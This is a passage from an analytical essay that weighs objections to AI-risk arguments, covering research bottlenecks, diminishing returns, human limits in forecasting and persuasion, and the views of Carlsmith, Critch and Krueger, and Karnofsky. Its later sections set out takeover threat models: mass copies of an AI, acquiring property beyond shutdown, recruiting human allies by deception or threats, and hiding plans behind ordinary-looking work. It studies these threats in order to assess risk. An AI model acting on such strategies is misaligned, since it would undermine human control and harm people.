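Under Amdahl's law in computer science, the part of a process that can't speed up limits how much faster the whole can become. Thorstad (2024) uses the same reasoning in *Against the singularity hypothesis* to argue that if nine-tenths of a process can speed up and the rest can't, the whole can never become more than ten times faster. For the law's formula to give Yudkowsky's guess of 50, thinking would have to take up about 98% of the time.

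Chollet is therefore right that another part of the system soon becomes the bottleneck. In the example, an AI that thinks 100 times faster than people gains almost nothing from thinking faster still. But he is wrong to infer that thinking wasn't a bottleneck to begin with, since faster thinking makes the project nearly five times as fast.

In this calculation, waiting for experiments limits the speed of research but not the level it finally reaches. People also have to wait 20 days for each experiment. In ten years they would finish about 36 projects and the AI about 175, so the AI would do a century of human research in 21 years, and it could then continue. Some knowledge may be impossible for anyone to obtain, but that would keep AI from getting ahead only if people had nearly reached the limit already.

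The formula also assumes that the AI needs as many experiments as people do. If it chose them well enough to need only half as many, it would be 9.6 times as fast as people instead of 4.8. Yudkowsky expects fast-thinking researchers to adapt by running smaller experiments that finish sooner.

How far they can adapt depends on the field. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* considers two bottlenecks in AI research. A fixed supply of computing power limits how many experiments can run at once, and training a new model can take months. Forethought expects both to slow progress but finds plausible ways around them, because better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. If the AI in the example also halved the time its experiments took, each project would take 10.8 days, and the overall speed-up would rise to 9.3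 times.

Medicine is less flexible, because finding a drug faster doesn't make patients respond to it sooner. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient in a Phase 3 trial a dose of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it had found with AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently capable AI could avoid depending on the rest of the economy, for example by learning to design proteins well enough to build its own biological machinery. In an article that Epoch AI summarised in July 2026, the organisation's researchers JS Denain and Anson Ho object that such forecasts consider only how capable AI will become, not how hard the technology is to build. Their criticism applies to Yudkowsky's example, which assumes that the AI has already solved the hardest part.

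### Thorstad on ideas that get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad criticizes a claim close to the one Chollet rejects. This claim, which Thorstad calls the singularity hypothesis, is that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. In a model of Bostrom's that Thorstad cites, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence, which its defenders haven't provided. He doesn't argue that it is physically impossible.

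Besides bottlenecks, one of Thorstad's main reasons is that research gets harder as it goes on. He compares it to fishing in a deep pond, where the fish that are easy to catch go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Thorstad says the difficulty lies mainly in the problems and would slow down any researcher, though AI might be better than people at keeping track of a large body of knowledge.

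His example from computing supports him less clearly. He reports that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and that the industry kept up Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity every two years, only by using vastly more money and labour. But at that pace, chip capacity doubled 21.5 times in those 43 years and grew about 3 million times larger. Each doubling needed only about 14% more research than the one before.

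Suppose an AI does research twice as fast each time its ability doubles, and the first doubling takes a year. If each doubling needs 14% more research than the last, the second takes 0.57 years, the third about 0.32, and even an endless series of doublings takes less than two and a half years in total. If each needs three times as much research as the last, the second takes 1.5 years, the third 2.25, and the tenth more than 38. So diminishing returns prevent an explosion only if the research needed for each doubling grows faster than the AI's research speed.

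Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth for AI, but the first is too simple because it ignores bottlenecks. If every doubling required a training run of at least three months, a thousandfold increase, which is about ten doublings, would take at least two and a half years. Thorstad's two reasons are therefore stronger together than separately.

These objections are strongest against the most extreme forecasts. Thorstad himself says that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. AI might need no more than that to gain a decisive advantage over people. Slow improvement could also get it there, though people would have longer to notice the danger and respond.

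### Evidence from AI companies in 2026

*When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes a workshop on the growing use of AI in AI research. It reports that some observers see this trend as a step towards fully automated research, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

Commercial programming has a bottleneck much like the one in Chollet's factory with a faster conveyor belt. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes a study of more than 700 software firms, in which AI agents greatly increased the amount of code developers wrote but not the amount of software companies shipped. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a French report on Developpez.com, attributes this to human review. Requests for review nearly doubled, and reviews took 49% longer.

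Google DeepMind's safety report on one of its models, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), similarly concluded in October that AI had brought "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research and development, although it was taking over some parts of the work. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI was writing more than 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. Amdahl's law makes the result less surprising. If writing code took up a quarter of researchers' time, a machine that did it instantly would speed up the whole process by only a third.

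A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, seemed to say the opposite. He told the Financial Times that AI's help in building its successors was a significant factor in the lab's better models and faster releases (summarised in Faridi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*). Google had launched four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18.

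An executive's remarks in an interview are weaker evidence than the lab's own assessment, particularly since Google also planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026. But both statements could be true. If each new model is harder to improve than the last, as Thorstad would expect, researchers might need a lot of help from AI just to maintain the previous rate of progress. AI's contribution may also have grown since Google collected its data. The share of code changes that were mostly AI's work rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September.

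METR's estimate that AI might be doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic is harder to reconcile with Chollet's claim that brains were never a significant bottleneck. Under Amdahl's law, AI can double the speed of research only if the work it speeds up previously took at least half the time.

Some bottlenecks are also likely to last longer than others. Better AI can't do much about the time a patient takes to respond to a drug. But if research is slow because people have to check the code AI writes, more reliable AI could remove that bottleneck, and research could then speed up quite suddenly.

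## The objection that humans are already near the limit

If people already did most things nearly as well as they can be done, AI would have little room to get ahead of them, however fast it improved. François Chollet sees this limit in how efficiently a mind can learn, the physicist David Deutsch in what a mind can understand, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in how predictable the world is. Showing that some limit exists is usually easy, but the objection also requires people to be close to it, and the evidence for that is much thinner.

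### Chollet on making the ball rounder

In his 2017 essay, Chollet looked for limits mostly outside the machine. He later called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", in a post that Towell quotes and criticises in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. The ratio is how efficiently a mind turns experience into knowledge it can use in new situations. On this view, making a mind more intelligent is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller, because further improvement hardly matters once the mind is close to the bound.

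For example, suppose a learner must find the right one of 1,024 equally likely rules by asking yes-or-no questions. The best possible question halves the number of rules left, so no method can average fewer than 10 questions. If people need 12, a perfect mind would save only two, but if they need 100, it would learn ten times as fast.

Chollet's conclusion holds only if people are like the learner who needs 12 questions, and the passage Towell quotes gives no estimate of how close they are. Towell offers some evidence for the conclusion: people scored about 85% on ARC, a set of visual puzzles Chollet designed to test learning from a few examples, and AI systems scored much lower. But this showed only that people were ahead of the machines of the time, and by late summer 2026 the best models had probably passed average people on puzzles of this kind. Towell takes the optimum to be Solomonoff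 induction, which no computer can run, so nobody can calculate how far people fall short of it.

Towell accepts that people are close to the bound on learning from few examples, but only for the kinds of problem our ancestors faced. Towell is wrong to think the no-free-lunch theorem guarantees that we are poor at other kinds, because the theorem concerns an average over mostly patternless problems. Still, it would be surprising if a brain that evolved for social life and toolmaking were also close to the best possible at predicting protein shapes.

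A high conversion ratio also isn't the same as a high level of ability. Suppose one learner absorbs 90% of each book and reads 1,000 books in a lifetime, while another absorbs only 1% but reads a million. If the books don't overlap, the first learns the equivalent of 900 books and the second 10,000, even though the second is much less intelligent in Chollet's sense.

### Deutsch on universal explainers

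Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that any other mind can. He expects that a true AGI would have the same range as we do and no more. He sets out the reasons in Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, recorded for the Dwarkesh Podcast:

1. The brain is a universal computer, so it can run any program if it has enough time and memory. (Demis Hassabis used the same premise to argue that brains are general.)
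2. The only limits on the brain's hardware are therefore its speed and memory.
3. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than we do, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking.
4. Even if some concept or feeling needed a special part that the brain lacks, a device that sent the right signals to the rest of the brain could do the same job.

The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that some ideas may be as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch answers that anyone who says something is impossible to understand has to explain why, and that without an explanation, one could suggest the same about anything.

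Patel doubts that everyone has the same range. He mentions a survey in which more than a fifth of Americans couldn't do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence, and asks whether these people could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch replies that a difficulty this common must lie in people's "software", meaning what they have learned and want to learn, and that they could acquire the necessary culture and knowledge. Patel thinks it simpler to suppose that people differ in cognitive ability. He also disputes that anyone could easily expand a brain's speed and memory.

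Deutsch may be right about what people could understand with unlimited time, but people competing with machines don't have unlimited time. He concedes that there are travelling-salesman problems that we couldn't solve in the age of the universe. Less extreme differences in speed matter too. If a machine performs a billion steps of a calculation in one second, a person who does one step per second could complete the same calculation, but it would take almost 32 years.

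Deutsch's third step has a similar problem with timing. AI systems already exist, but nobody can yet upgrade a brain to run at a computer's speed. If fast AI arrives first, people will face it with the brains they have now, and an upgrade that becomes possible fifty years later may be too late to help. Deutsch's argument about which minds could eventually be equals doesn't address who gains control in the meantime, which is the concern of the second-species argument.

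### Whether tools make up for speed and memory

Chollet also discounts machines' speed, working memory and perfect recall. He describes these advantages as "mostly things humans can also access through externalized cognitive tools", such as notebooks and databases.

Towell thinks this is the weakest part of his case. A notebook can store 500 variables, but a person can think about only a handful at once (the traditional estimate is about seven) and may miss patterns that involve many variables together. For example, suppose switches A and B are each on half the time, independently, and C is on exactly when A and B differ. Anyone who compares the switches two at a time will find no connection, although A and B together determine C.

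Towell goes too far in saying that patterns too big for working memory are invisible to us. If three of 500 switches were connected in this way, a patient person could find them by checking every group of three, using a notebook to get around the limit on memory. There are about 20.7 million groups, so at one per second, eight hours a day, the search would still take about two years. An ordinary computer could do it in seconds or minutes.

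The best defence of Chollet's view is that the person could use the computer too. Towell's main example, AlphaFold, partly supports this defence, since people built the program and use its results. Towell replies that nobody can follow the reasoning behind its predictions. This is tolerable with proteins because a laboratory can check the answer. It would be more serious if an AI made plans across many fields, because people who couldn't follow or check a plan would have to trust it, and the AI would then understand the situation better than they did.

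Arguments about AI risk depend on what a system can achieve, whether through efficient learning or through speed and a huge memory. Even if Chollet is right that machines will never be much more intelligent than people in his sense of the word, they could still outperform people at every task where speed matters.

### Irreducible error

Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this problem, because their limit applies to results. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that there are few real-world tasks on which people are so limited that AI can "blow past human performance" as it did in chess. On many other tasks, they think people are already close to the minimum possible error, because most of the error that remains is irreducible. Scott Alexander quotes their two concrete predictions in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten. They predict that AI will not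 meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They also predict that it will not meaningfully outperform them at persuading people to act against their own interests.

**Irreducible error** is the part of a prediction error that no amount of intelligence can remove, given the information available. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. Someone who always calls heads is right 70% of the time. Someone who calls heads only a fraction *q* of the time is right with probability

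0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.4*q*

which is largest when *q* is 1. No mind can average more than 70%, and a child who has watched a few dozen tosses will probably do as well as a superintelligence.

Forecasters usually give probabilities, and a common penalty is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). If the true probability is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the average penalty is

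*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

The first term is irreducible, and only the second depends on the forecaster. For the coin, the first term is 0.21, so that is the best possible score. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25, and someone who says 60% gets 0.22, which is three-quarters of the way from 0.25 to 0.21.

How much error is irreducible depends on the information available. A machine that measured the coin's speed and spin as it left the thumb might predict most tosses correctly. An AI that reads more reports than a team of analysts could, or knows which facts to look for, may likewise reduce error that seemed irreducible to them. Nobody knows the true value of *p* for an election, so nobody can calculate how much of a forecaster's error is irreducible. The clearest way to find out whether people are near the limit is to see whether anything forecasts more accurately than they do.

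### AI against the best human forecasters

Researchers have been comparing AI with top human forecasters since 2024, the year before Narayanan and Kapoor made their prediction. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that a small group of people were unusually good at predicting political and economic events, and he called them superforecasters. He is president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, a comparison of AI systems with superforecasters. On ForecastBench, a forecaster who always says 50% scores 50, and one who is always certain and right scores 100. Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that superforecasters score 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, and ordinary people 62.8.

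Harford remarks that people and computers are both much closer to guesswork than to perfection. But forecasters may not be able to close the gap between their scores and 100. The scale is based on the square root of the average Brier score, so if every question were like the 70% coin, a forecaster who knew the exact probability would score only about 54.

The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges a flaw in the comparison between AI systems and superforecasters in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and the AI systems are now answering different questions. The institute therefore has to adjust for difficulty, and the adjustment gets less reliable every year. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch makes the same complaint on behalf of Good Judgment, a company that employs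 superforecasters, and calls for a proper competition.

The forecasting website Metaculus runs something closer to one, in which a team of professional forecasters competes against a team of the best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's results so far. A score of 0 means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bot team's points per question against professionals |
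|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer gap is far too small to show that either side was better. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

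Results from other contests are similar. People took the top two places in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot was leading the summer cup in August. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he had changed his mind. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equals or beats top forecasters on traditional questions, though "equals" fits the Metaculus results better than "beats".

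Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, since AI has not meaningfully outperformed trained forecasters on geopolitics. But the tie gives little support to their explanation that humans are already near the limit, because a quickly improving AI will match the best people at some point whether they are near the limit or far below it. The bot team's gain between spring and summer was too small to count as a trend, so it is not yet clear from these results whether AI has plateaued or will soon pull ahead. Alexander expects the answer to be fairly clear by mid-2027 and decisive a year later.

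Most of the questions so far have also been traditional ones, such as who will win an election. One remaining challenge Alexander lists is conditional forecasting, such as estimating how one party's win would change the chance of a stock market crash. Anyone who makes plans needs such forecasts, and it isn't known how well AI can make them.

### How much room is left

Daniel Reeves, who has studied prediction markets, thinks that forecasters may already be close to the limit of what can be predicted. In a 2010 study of sports and cinema that he co-wrote, the markets' errors were only 3% to 6% smaller than those of simple statistical models. If clever, motivated traders could barely improve on these models, perhaps there was little left to predict.

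Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that sports leagues are deliberately made unpredictable, with salary caps and drafts that keep the teams even. In the sports data, the markets' Brier score was only about 0.04 better than always saying 50%. On Metaculus, where most questions are about geopolitics, professionals are about 0.13 better than that baseline. Forecasters there have already removed three times as much uncertainty as the sports results suggest is possible.

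Alexander then makes rough guesses about how far AI could go, on a scale where an average person scores about 0, professional forecasters 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. The last column shows what each score would mean for an event that has a 50% probability on a prediction market and later happens.

| Assumption | Highest AI score | Average AI forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves on people as much as markets improved on simple models | 56 | 54% |
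| AI improves on the best human team as much as that team improved on ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| The best forecasters are as far below the limit as chess champions | 85 | 62% |

For the third row, Alexander notes that a one-pawn handicap was once enough for a champion to beat the best chess program, but the handicap has grown to 2.4 pawns and may still be growing. None of these analogies is a measurement, and he admits that his conversions are rough. In the second analogy, a team called Samotsvety has used more practice and better tools to apparently outperform the ordinary superforecasters who might have seemed close to the maximum in 2010, so trained people in general were not at the limit. He puts the chance that AI will go far beyond top forecasters at about 70%.

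Even an improvement from 50% to 54% can matter in a contest for power, because small advantages add up over many decisions. Suppose one gambler knows that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, while another believes it is 65% and sells tickets for 65 cents that pay a dollar on heads. Both would predict heads on every toss, so they are right equally often. But if the first gambler buys one ticket per toss, he makes an average profit of 5 cents a ticket, and after 1,000 tickets he has a better than 99.9% chance of being ahead. Irreducible error limits how well anyone can predict a single toss, but it doesn't prevent the gambler with the better estimate from profiting over many tosses.

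Speed multiplies such an advantage. One founder told Alexander that his company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Astral Codex Ten suggests that this may not have required better judgment than the best people have. A person might need several hours to find and analyse one mispriced bet, whereas an AI can bet on hundreds of markets every week. The founder didn't expect to repeat this, because his AI had already taken most of the easy profits and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest.

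### Persuasion experiments

AI has done better against people in persuasion experiments, but its opponents have been weaker. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate online against either another person or GPT-4, and measured how far their opinions moved. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive than people in 64% of the comparisons that had a winner. Without this information, it had no clear advantage.

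A second experiment comes closer to testing whether AI can get people to act against their own interests, rather than just change their opinions in a debate. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues paid people for correct quiz answers while a partner tried to talk them into a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for succeeding. The model persuaded people more often than the human partners did, for both right and wrong answers, and people who followed its wrong advice lost money.

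AI did not face professional negotiators, salespeople or fraudsters in either experiment, so Narayanan and Kapoor can still say that nobody has shown AI to be better than trained people. The stakes were also small, since losing a quiz bonus matters much less than losing one's savings. But both models are now far behind the best ones, and the results make it harder to assume that human persuaders in general are near the limit.

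Persuasiveness must have some maximum, since some people will not change their minds whatever anyone says. Even at that maximum, a model could speak to far more people than a human persuader could. Someone who has 20 serious conversations a day would need 137 years to have a million, while copies of a model could have that many in a day.

### Hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasting is a better place to look for room for improvement, because forecasters can check thousands of predictions against what happened. It also has a generally accepted limit. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in measuring today's weather grow into large errors later, and each further day of useful forecasts is harder to gain than the last. If an error doubles every day and a half, for example, halving the initial error makes forecasts useful for another day and a half, and making it ten times smaller adds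 only five days.

Even so, Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its hurricane model could predict storms' paths about a day and a half further ahead than a leading conventional model, with the same accuracy. In that year's hurricane season, the model's predictions of storms' paths were also more accurate than the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center. The center's forecasters are trained specialists who can consult many computer models, including AI ones, so they resemble the well-equipped human teams in Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction.

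Their prediction was about geopolitics, where AI has much less to learn from. Weather agencies have decades of detailed global records, while a country may hold an election only every few years, under conditions that never quite repeat. The hurricane results therefore don't show that AI will pull ahead in political forecasting, but they do show how easily people can mistake the limit of their methods for the limit of what is predictable. Before the new model, nobody could tell from the size of the errors alone how much came from chaos and how much a better method would remove.

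## Which parts of the risk arguments the objections reach

The table below compares the objections. Its middle columns cover the three readings of "exceeds humans", and its last column refers to Ngo's four premises: (1) people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, (2) these AIs will be agents with large-scale goals, (3) their goals will be misaligned, and (4) they will gain control of humanity's future.

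| Objection | Defeats a higher place on a single scale? | Defeats dominance? | Defeats decisive advantage? | Premises it touches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence has many dimensions | Yes, for many pairs of minds | No | No | 1, but only its wording |
| No single machine will do everything better | No | Yes, as long as people lead at something | Only if the AI needs the ability it lacks | 1 and 4 |
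| No-free-lunch theorems | No | Only across all possible problems | No | None |
| All intelligence is specialised | No | No | No | 2 |
| Human data sets a ceiling | No | Unsettled for work that is hard to check | Unsettled for the same reason | 1 and 4 |
| The environment limits intelligence | No | No | No, but it could cause delay | "Much" in 1, and 4 |
| Humans are already near the limit | No | No | Partly, in fields where it is true | "Much" in 1, and 4 |

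Kelly's point about dimensions shows that a single scale can't rank all minds. It doesn't apply to the other two readings, because a machine that is ahead on every ability ranks higher whatever the weights, and adding up scores doesn't settle a contest for power. It therefore affects only the wording of the first premise.

His prediction that no single machine will do everything better is stronger. As long as it holds, it rules out strict dominance, but whether it also protects anyone depends on what the machine does worse. For example, an AI that can't tell when people are deceiving it might lose a contest it would otherwise win. The prediction therefore bears on the fourth premise as well as the first.

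The no-free-lunch theorems don't affect any of the premises, which are about the actual world and not an average over all possible ones. LeCun's objection doesn't defeat any of the three readings, since he himself proposes aiming for a machine that can learn to beat people at any task they do. But his objection does give some reason to doubt the second premise, because if specialised systems are better or cheaper, companies might build something like Drexler's collection of services and have less use for autonomous agents.

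The claim that human data sets a ceiling on AI ability has failed in mathematics. But performance in military and political strategy may be too hard to score for that result to apply there, so it remains unresolved whether the objection applies to the arguments about dominance and decisive advantage.

The last two objections are about the size and speed of AI's lead. An AI that matched people wherever they had reached the limit of possible performance, and beat them elsewhere, would still dominate them, but it might not be "much" more intelligent. These objections matter more for the fourth premise. An AI can't gain power by forecasting elections if nothing can forecast them much better than people already do, and slow experiments give people more time to react.

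None of the objections applies to the third premise. An unfamiliar mix of strengths and weaknesses in an AI might even make misaligned goals harder to notice, because people would know less about what to look for.

### What Carlsmith's argument requires

Ngo's first premise asks for more than some other versions of the risk argument do. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out a six-premise argument that he wrote while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. His first premise is that by 2070 people will be able to build, at an affordable cost, AI systems with three properties:

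- **Advanced capability.** They outperform the best humans on "some set of tasks" that give significant power in today's world to whoever does them at an advanced level.
- **Agentic planning.** They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** Those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

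Carlsmith's examples of such tasks are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. He therefore names the abilities in advance, which a claim about decisive advantage requires. Many smaller systems can together satisfy the capability condition if they more or less fully automate the tasks. He says explicitly that they needn't amount to human-level AI, AGI or superintelligence.

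This wording avoids most of Kelly's objection. Carlsmith accepts that intelligence is "highly multi-dimensional", but says that houses are too, and that a mansion can still be better to live in than a shack. Readers who dislike the word "intelligence" can substitute "cognitive abilities like planning, learning, communicating". The wording also allows for LeCun's specialists, since one system could do the research and another the hacking.

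Carlsmith's argument still requires some breadth, because it depends on strategic awareness. He counts AlphaGo as a planner, but it isn't strategically aware, since its model of the world covers only the Go board. A strategically aware system could answer, about as well as people can, questions such as what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. So his argument requires a system that understands the world about as broadly as people do but is superhuman at only a few tasks. LeCun's objection applies to his argument because he lists the benefits of specialisation among the reasons an automated economy might make little use of agents that plan.

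If humans are near the limit of intelligence, an AI could meet Carlsmith's condition by being only slightly better than the best human strategists, and it might gain very little power from that advantage. Carlsmith admits that his condition is imprecise and that he has erred on the side of including weaker systems, some of which might not be very threatening even in combination. He has not heard of a threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he doubts that one exists.

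He also writes that human abilities are "nowhere near any sort of hard limit", and like Kaura he points to biological constraints on the brain that computers don't share. For instance, a modern computer's clock can run about ten million times faster than a neuron can fire. This is good evidence that some possible mind could think much faster than ours. It doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because the limit they describe depends on how predictable the world is, and a faster clock can't remove irreducible error.

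Doubts about capability can greatly lower Carlsmith's estimate of the risk. In 2021 he gave his first premise a probability of about 65% and the whole argument about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022. Because he multiplies the probabilities of his premises, a critic who lowered the 65% to 20% and accepted everything else would have cut the original 5% to about 1.5%. Many people would still consider a 1.5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity worth a great deal of effort to avoid.

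Progress since 2021 has made the capability condition easier to imagine, but AI doesn't yet clearly meet it. Even at Google DeepMind, most code changes still needed human help in autumn 2026, so AI was far from fully automating research.

### Prepotent AI

Defining dangerous AI by its effects sets an even lower requirement for intelligence. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, call an AI system or technology "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the world at least as much as humanity has, and no group of people could stop or reverse the transformation. They think AI could conceivably cause human extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence or being able to reason about everything.

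Objections about the nature of intelligence don't apply to this definition, because it doesn't mention intelligence. Something can be very hard to stop without being intelligent. Carlsmith's examples of harmful things that copy themselves include pathogens and computer viruses, which don't plan or understand anything.

But defining prepotent AI by its effects doesn't show that any AI will ever have them. Anyone who argues that a particular AI would be prepotent has to explain what it could do and why people couldn't stop it, and the objections about limits apply to that explanation. If a transformation depended on years of building factories and running experiments, people would have years to interrupt it. Chollet's bottlenecks are therefore a stronger objection to the claim that an AI would be "unstoppable" than to the claim that it would be "at least as transformative as humanity".

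Critch and Krueger also list the danger that developers don't recognise prepotence when they have created it. An uneven profile of abilities could make this mistake more likely, because someone who has just watched a model fail at a child's puzzle may find it hard to believe that the same model could do something nobody can undo.

They also list "human enfeeblement" among the social conditions that could make AI more dangerous. Even if AI never improved beyond some ceiling, its advantage over people could still grow if they stopped practising a skill and got worse at it.

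### Hundreds of millions of human-level systems

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, thinks that AI could defeat humanity without being more intelligent than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, he imagines an AI that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do. He puts aside why such AIs would turn against people and asks only whether they would win if they did.

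His argument depends on the difference between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it. It has the following steps:

1. Training the first AI of this kind takes an enormous amount of computing power, and running one copy takes very little by comparison.
2. Whoever trained it can use the same computers to run copies. Based on a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky estimates that they could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population.
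3. The copies can earn money to rent or buy more hardware, and do research on how to run more copies on the hardware they have.
4. Eventually the AIs rival humanity in numbers and resources. If they coordinate, they can acquire property where people can't easily shut them down, and then build up the means to overpower everyone else.

The second step allows for a large error. Karnofsky calculates that the initial copies would outnumber Google's employees by more than a thousand to one. If his estimate were a hundred times too high, the copies would still outnumber the employees by more than ten to one.

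Karnofsky's argument doesn't require any copy of an AI to be better than a skilled person. It would therefore survive even if human data strictly limited a model to equaling the people it learned from, or if humans were near the limit on most tasks.

In another respect, though, he requires more than Carlsmith does, because an AI that can do everything a remote worker can do has no serious gaps in that kind of work. Many of today's models are superhuman at some parts of it and poor at others, so they are neither "human-level" nor "superhuman" in a straightforward sense. Making more copies doesn't help, because the copies share the same gaps. If one model can't judge which line of research is promising, a hundred million copies can't either, unless different instructions or further training make some of them better at it.

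Having many copies of an AI also helps less with some kinds of work than with others. A hundred million copies can write a hundred million programs at the same time, but they can't make a 20-day experiment finish in less than 20 days. They could run many different experiments at once only if they had enough laboratories, which take time to build.

Carlsmith expects dangerous systems to appear alongside many other kinds of AI, some of which could help people control them. Hostile AIs may then have to outmatch people equipped with other AIs, not just unaided humans. Cold Takes answers that this balance fails if AIs around the world, including those people rely on for help, coordinate against humans. That is correct, but the conclusion then depends on widespread misalignment and successful cooperation between AIs, and their intelligence guarantees neither.

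### A plan that needs five abilities

Suppose that an AI's plan for gaining power requires five abilities, and that the plan fails if any one of them does. The AI succeeds with probability 0.9 at four of them and 0.1 at the fifth. If the successes are independent, the whole plan works with probability

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 0.066

or about 7%. Brilliance elsewhere can't make up for the weak ability. If the AI became perfect at the other four, the plan would still work only 10% of the time. Those who emphasise the unevenness of AI are right about cases like this, and a savant system could fail at gaining power for exactly this reason.

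Now suppose that people, or another AI, supply the fifth ability and succeed at it with probability 0.9. The plan then works with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%, even though the AI hasn't improved. If the AI instead finds a plan that doesn't involve the fifth ability, the probability is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. An uneven profile therefore protects people only while the weak ability is necessary and the AI can't get it elsewhere.

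An AI could easily get some of the abilities it lacks from elsewhere. Machines still handle objects badly, for example, but an AI with money could pay people to do it. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could recruit human allies by deceiving them, threatening them or making them sincere promises. The allies could rent servers and buy property in their own names, which would also make it harder for the authorities to see who was in control.

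However, recruiting people requires another ability, at which the AI may also fail. If it finds suitable help only half the time and otherwise has to rely on its own 0.1 chance of success, its average chance of success at the fifth ability is 0.5, and the plan works about 33% of the time. Helpers can also give the plan away. If each had a 5% chance of alerting the authorities, a plan with 20 helpers would stay secret only about 36% of the time.

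Lacking an ability would therefore limit an AI's danger to people most if the AI couldn't buy that ability without revealing what it was doing, or couldn't use it without understanding the results. Judging whether a secret plan is going well might be such an ability. An AI could ask an expert, but it would have to explain enough of the plan for the expert to judge it, and would then have to recognise good advice.

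The result also depends on the assumption that the AI gets only one attempt. With ten independent attempts at the original 7% plan, the chance of at least one success would be about 49%. People who noticed a failed attempt would probably respond in ways that made the next one harder. If the AI could fail without anyone noticing, its weak ability would protect people much less.

### Limits on speed and foresight

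Even objections that don't show superiority is impossible can give reasons to expect a takeover to be slower or less certain. In the earlier example, a research project took people 100 days, including 20 days of waiting for an experiment. If an AI's takeover plan required 30 such projects, each building on the last, people would need more than eight years to finish them. An AI that thought instantly would still need 600 days, giving people about 20 months to discover the plan.

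That time is useful only if people notice warning signs. Cold Takes compares AIs waiting for their chance to a population before a revolution, which mostly avoids attacks that are bound to fail and then rises up quickly once it might win. On this view there would be some warning signs, but not necessarily enough to prevent a takeover. A slow plan whose early steps look like ordinary, profitable work could give people very little usable warning.

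Irreducible error can limit how decisive an advantage in intelligence is. Suppose a plan needs ten independent events to go the right way, each has an 80% chance of doing so, and nobody can influence or predict them any better than that. The plan then works about 11% of the time, whether the planner is a person or a superintelligence. This is an obstacle to the long, intricate schemes that people sometimes imagine a superintelligence carrying out flawlessly.

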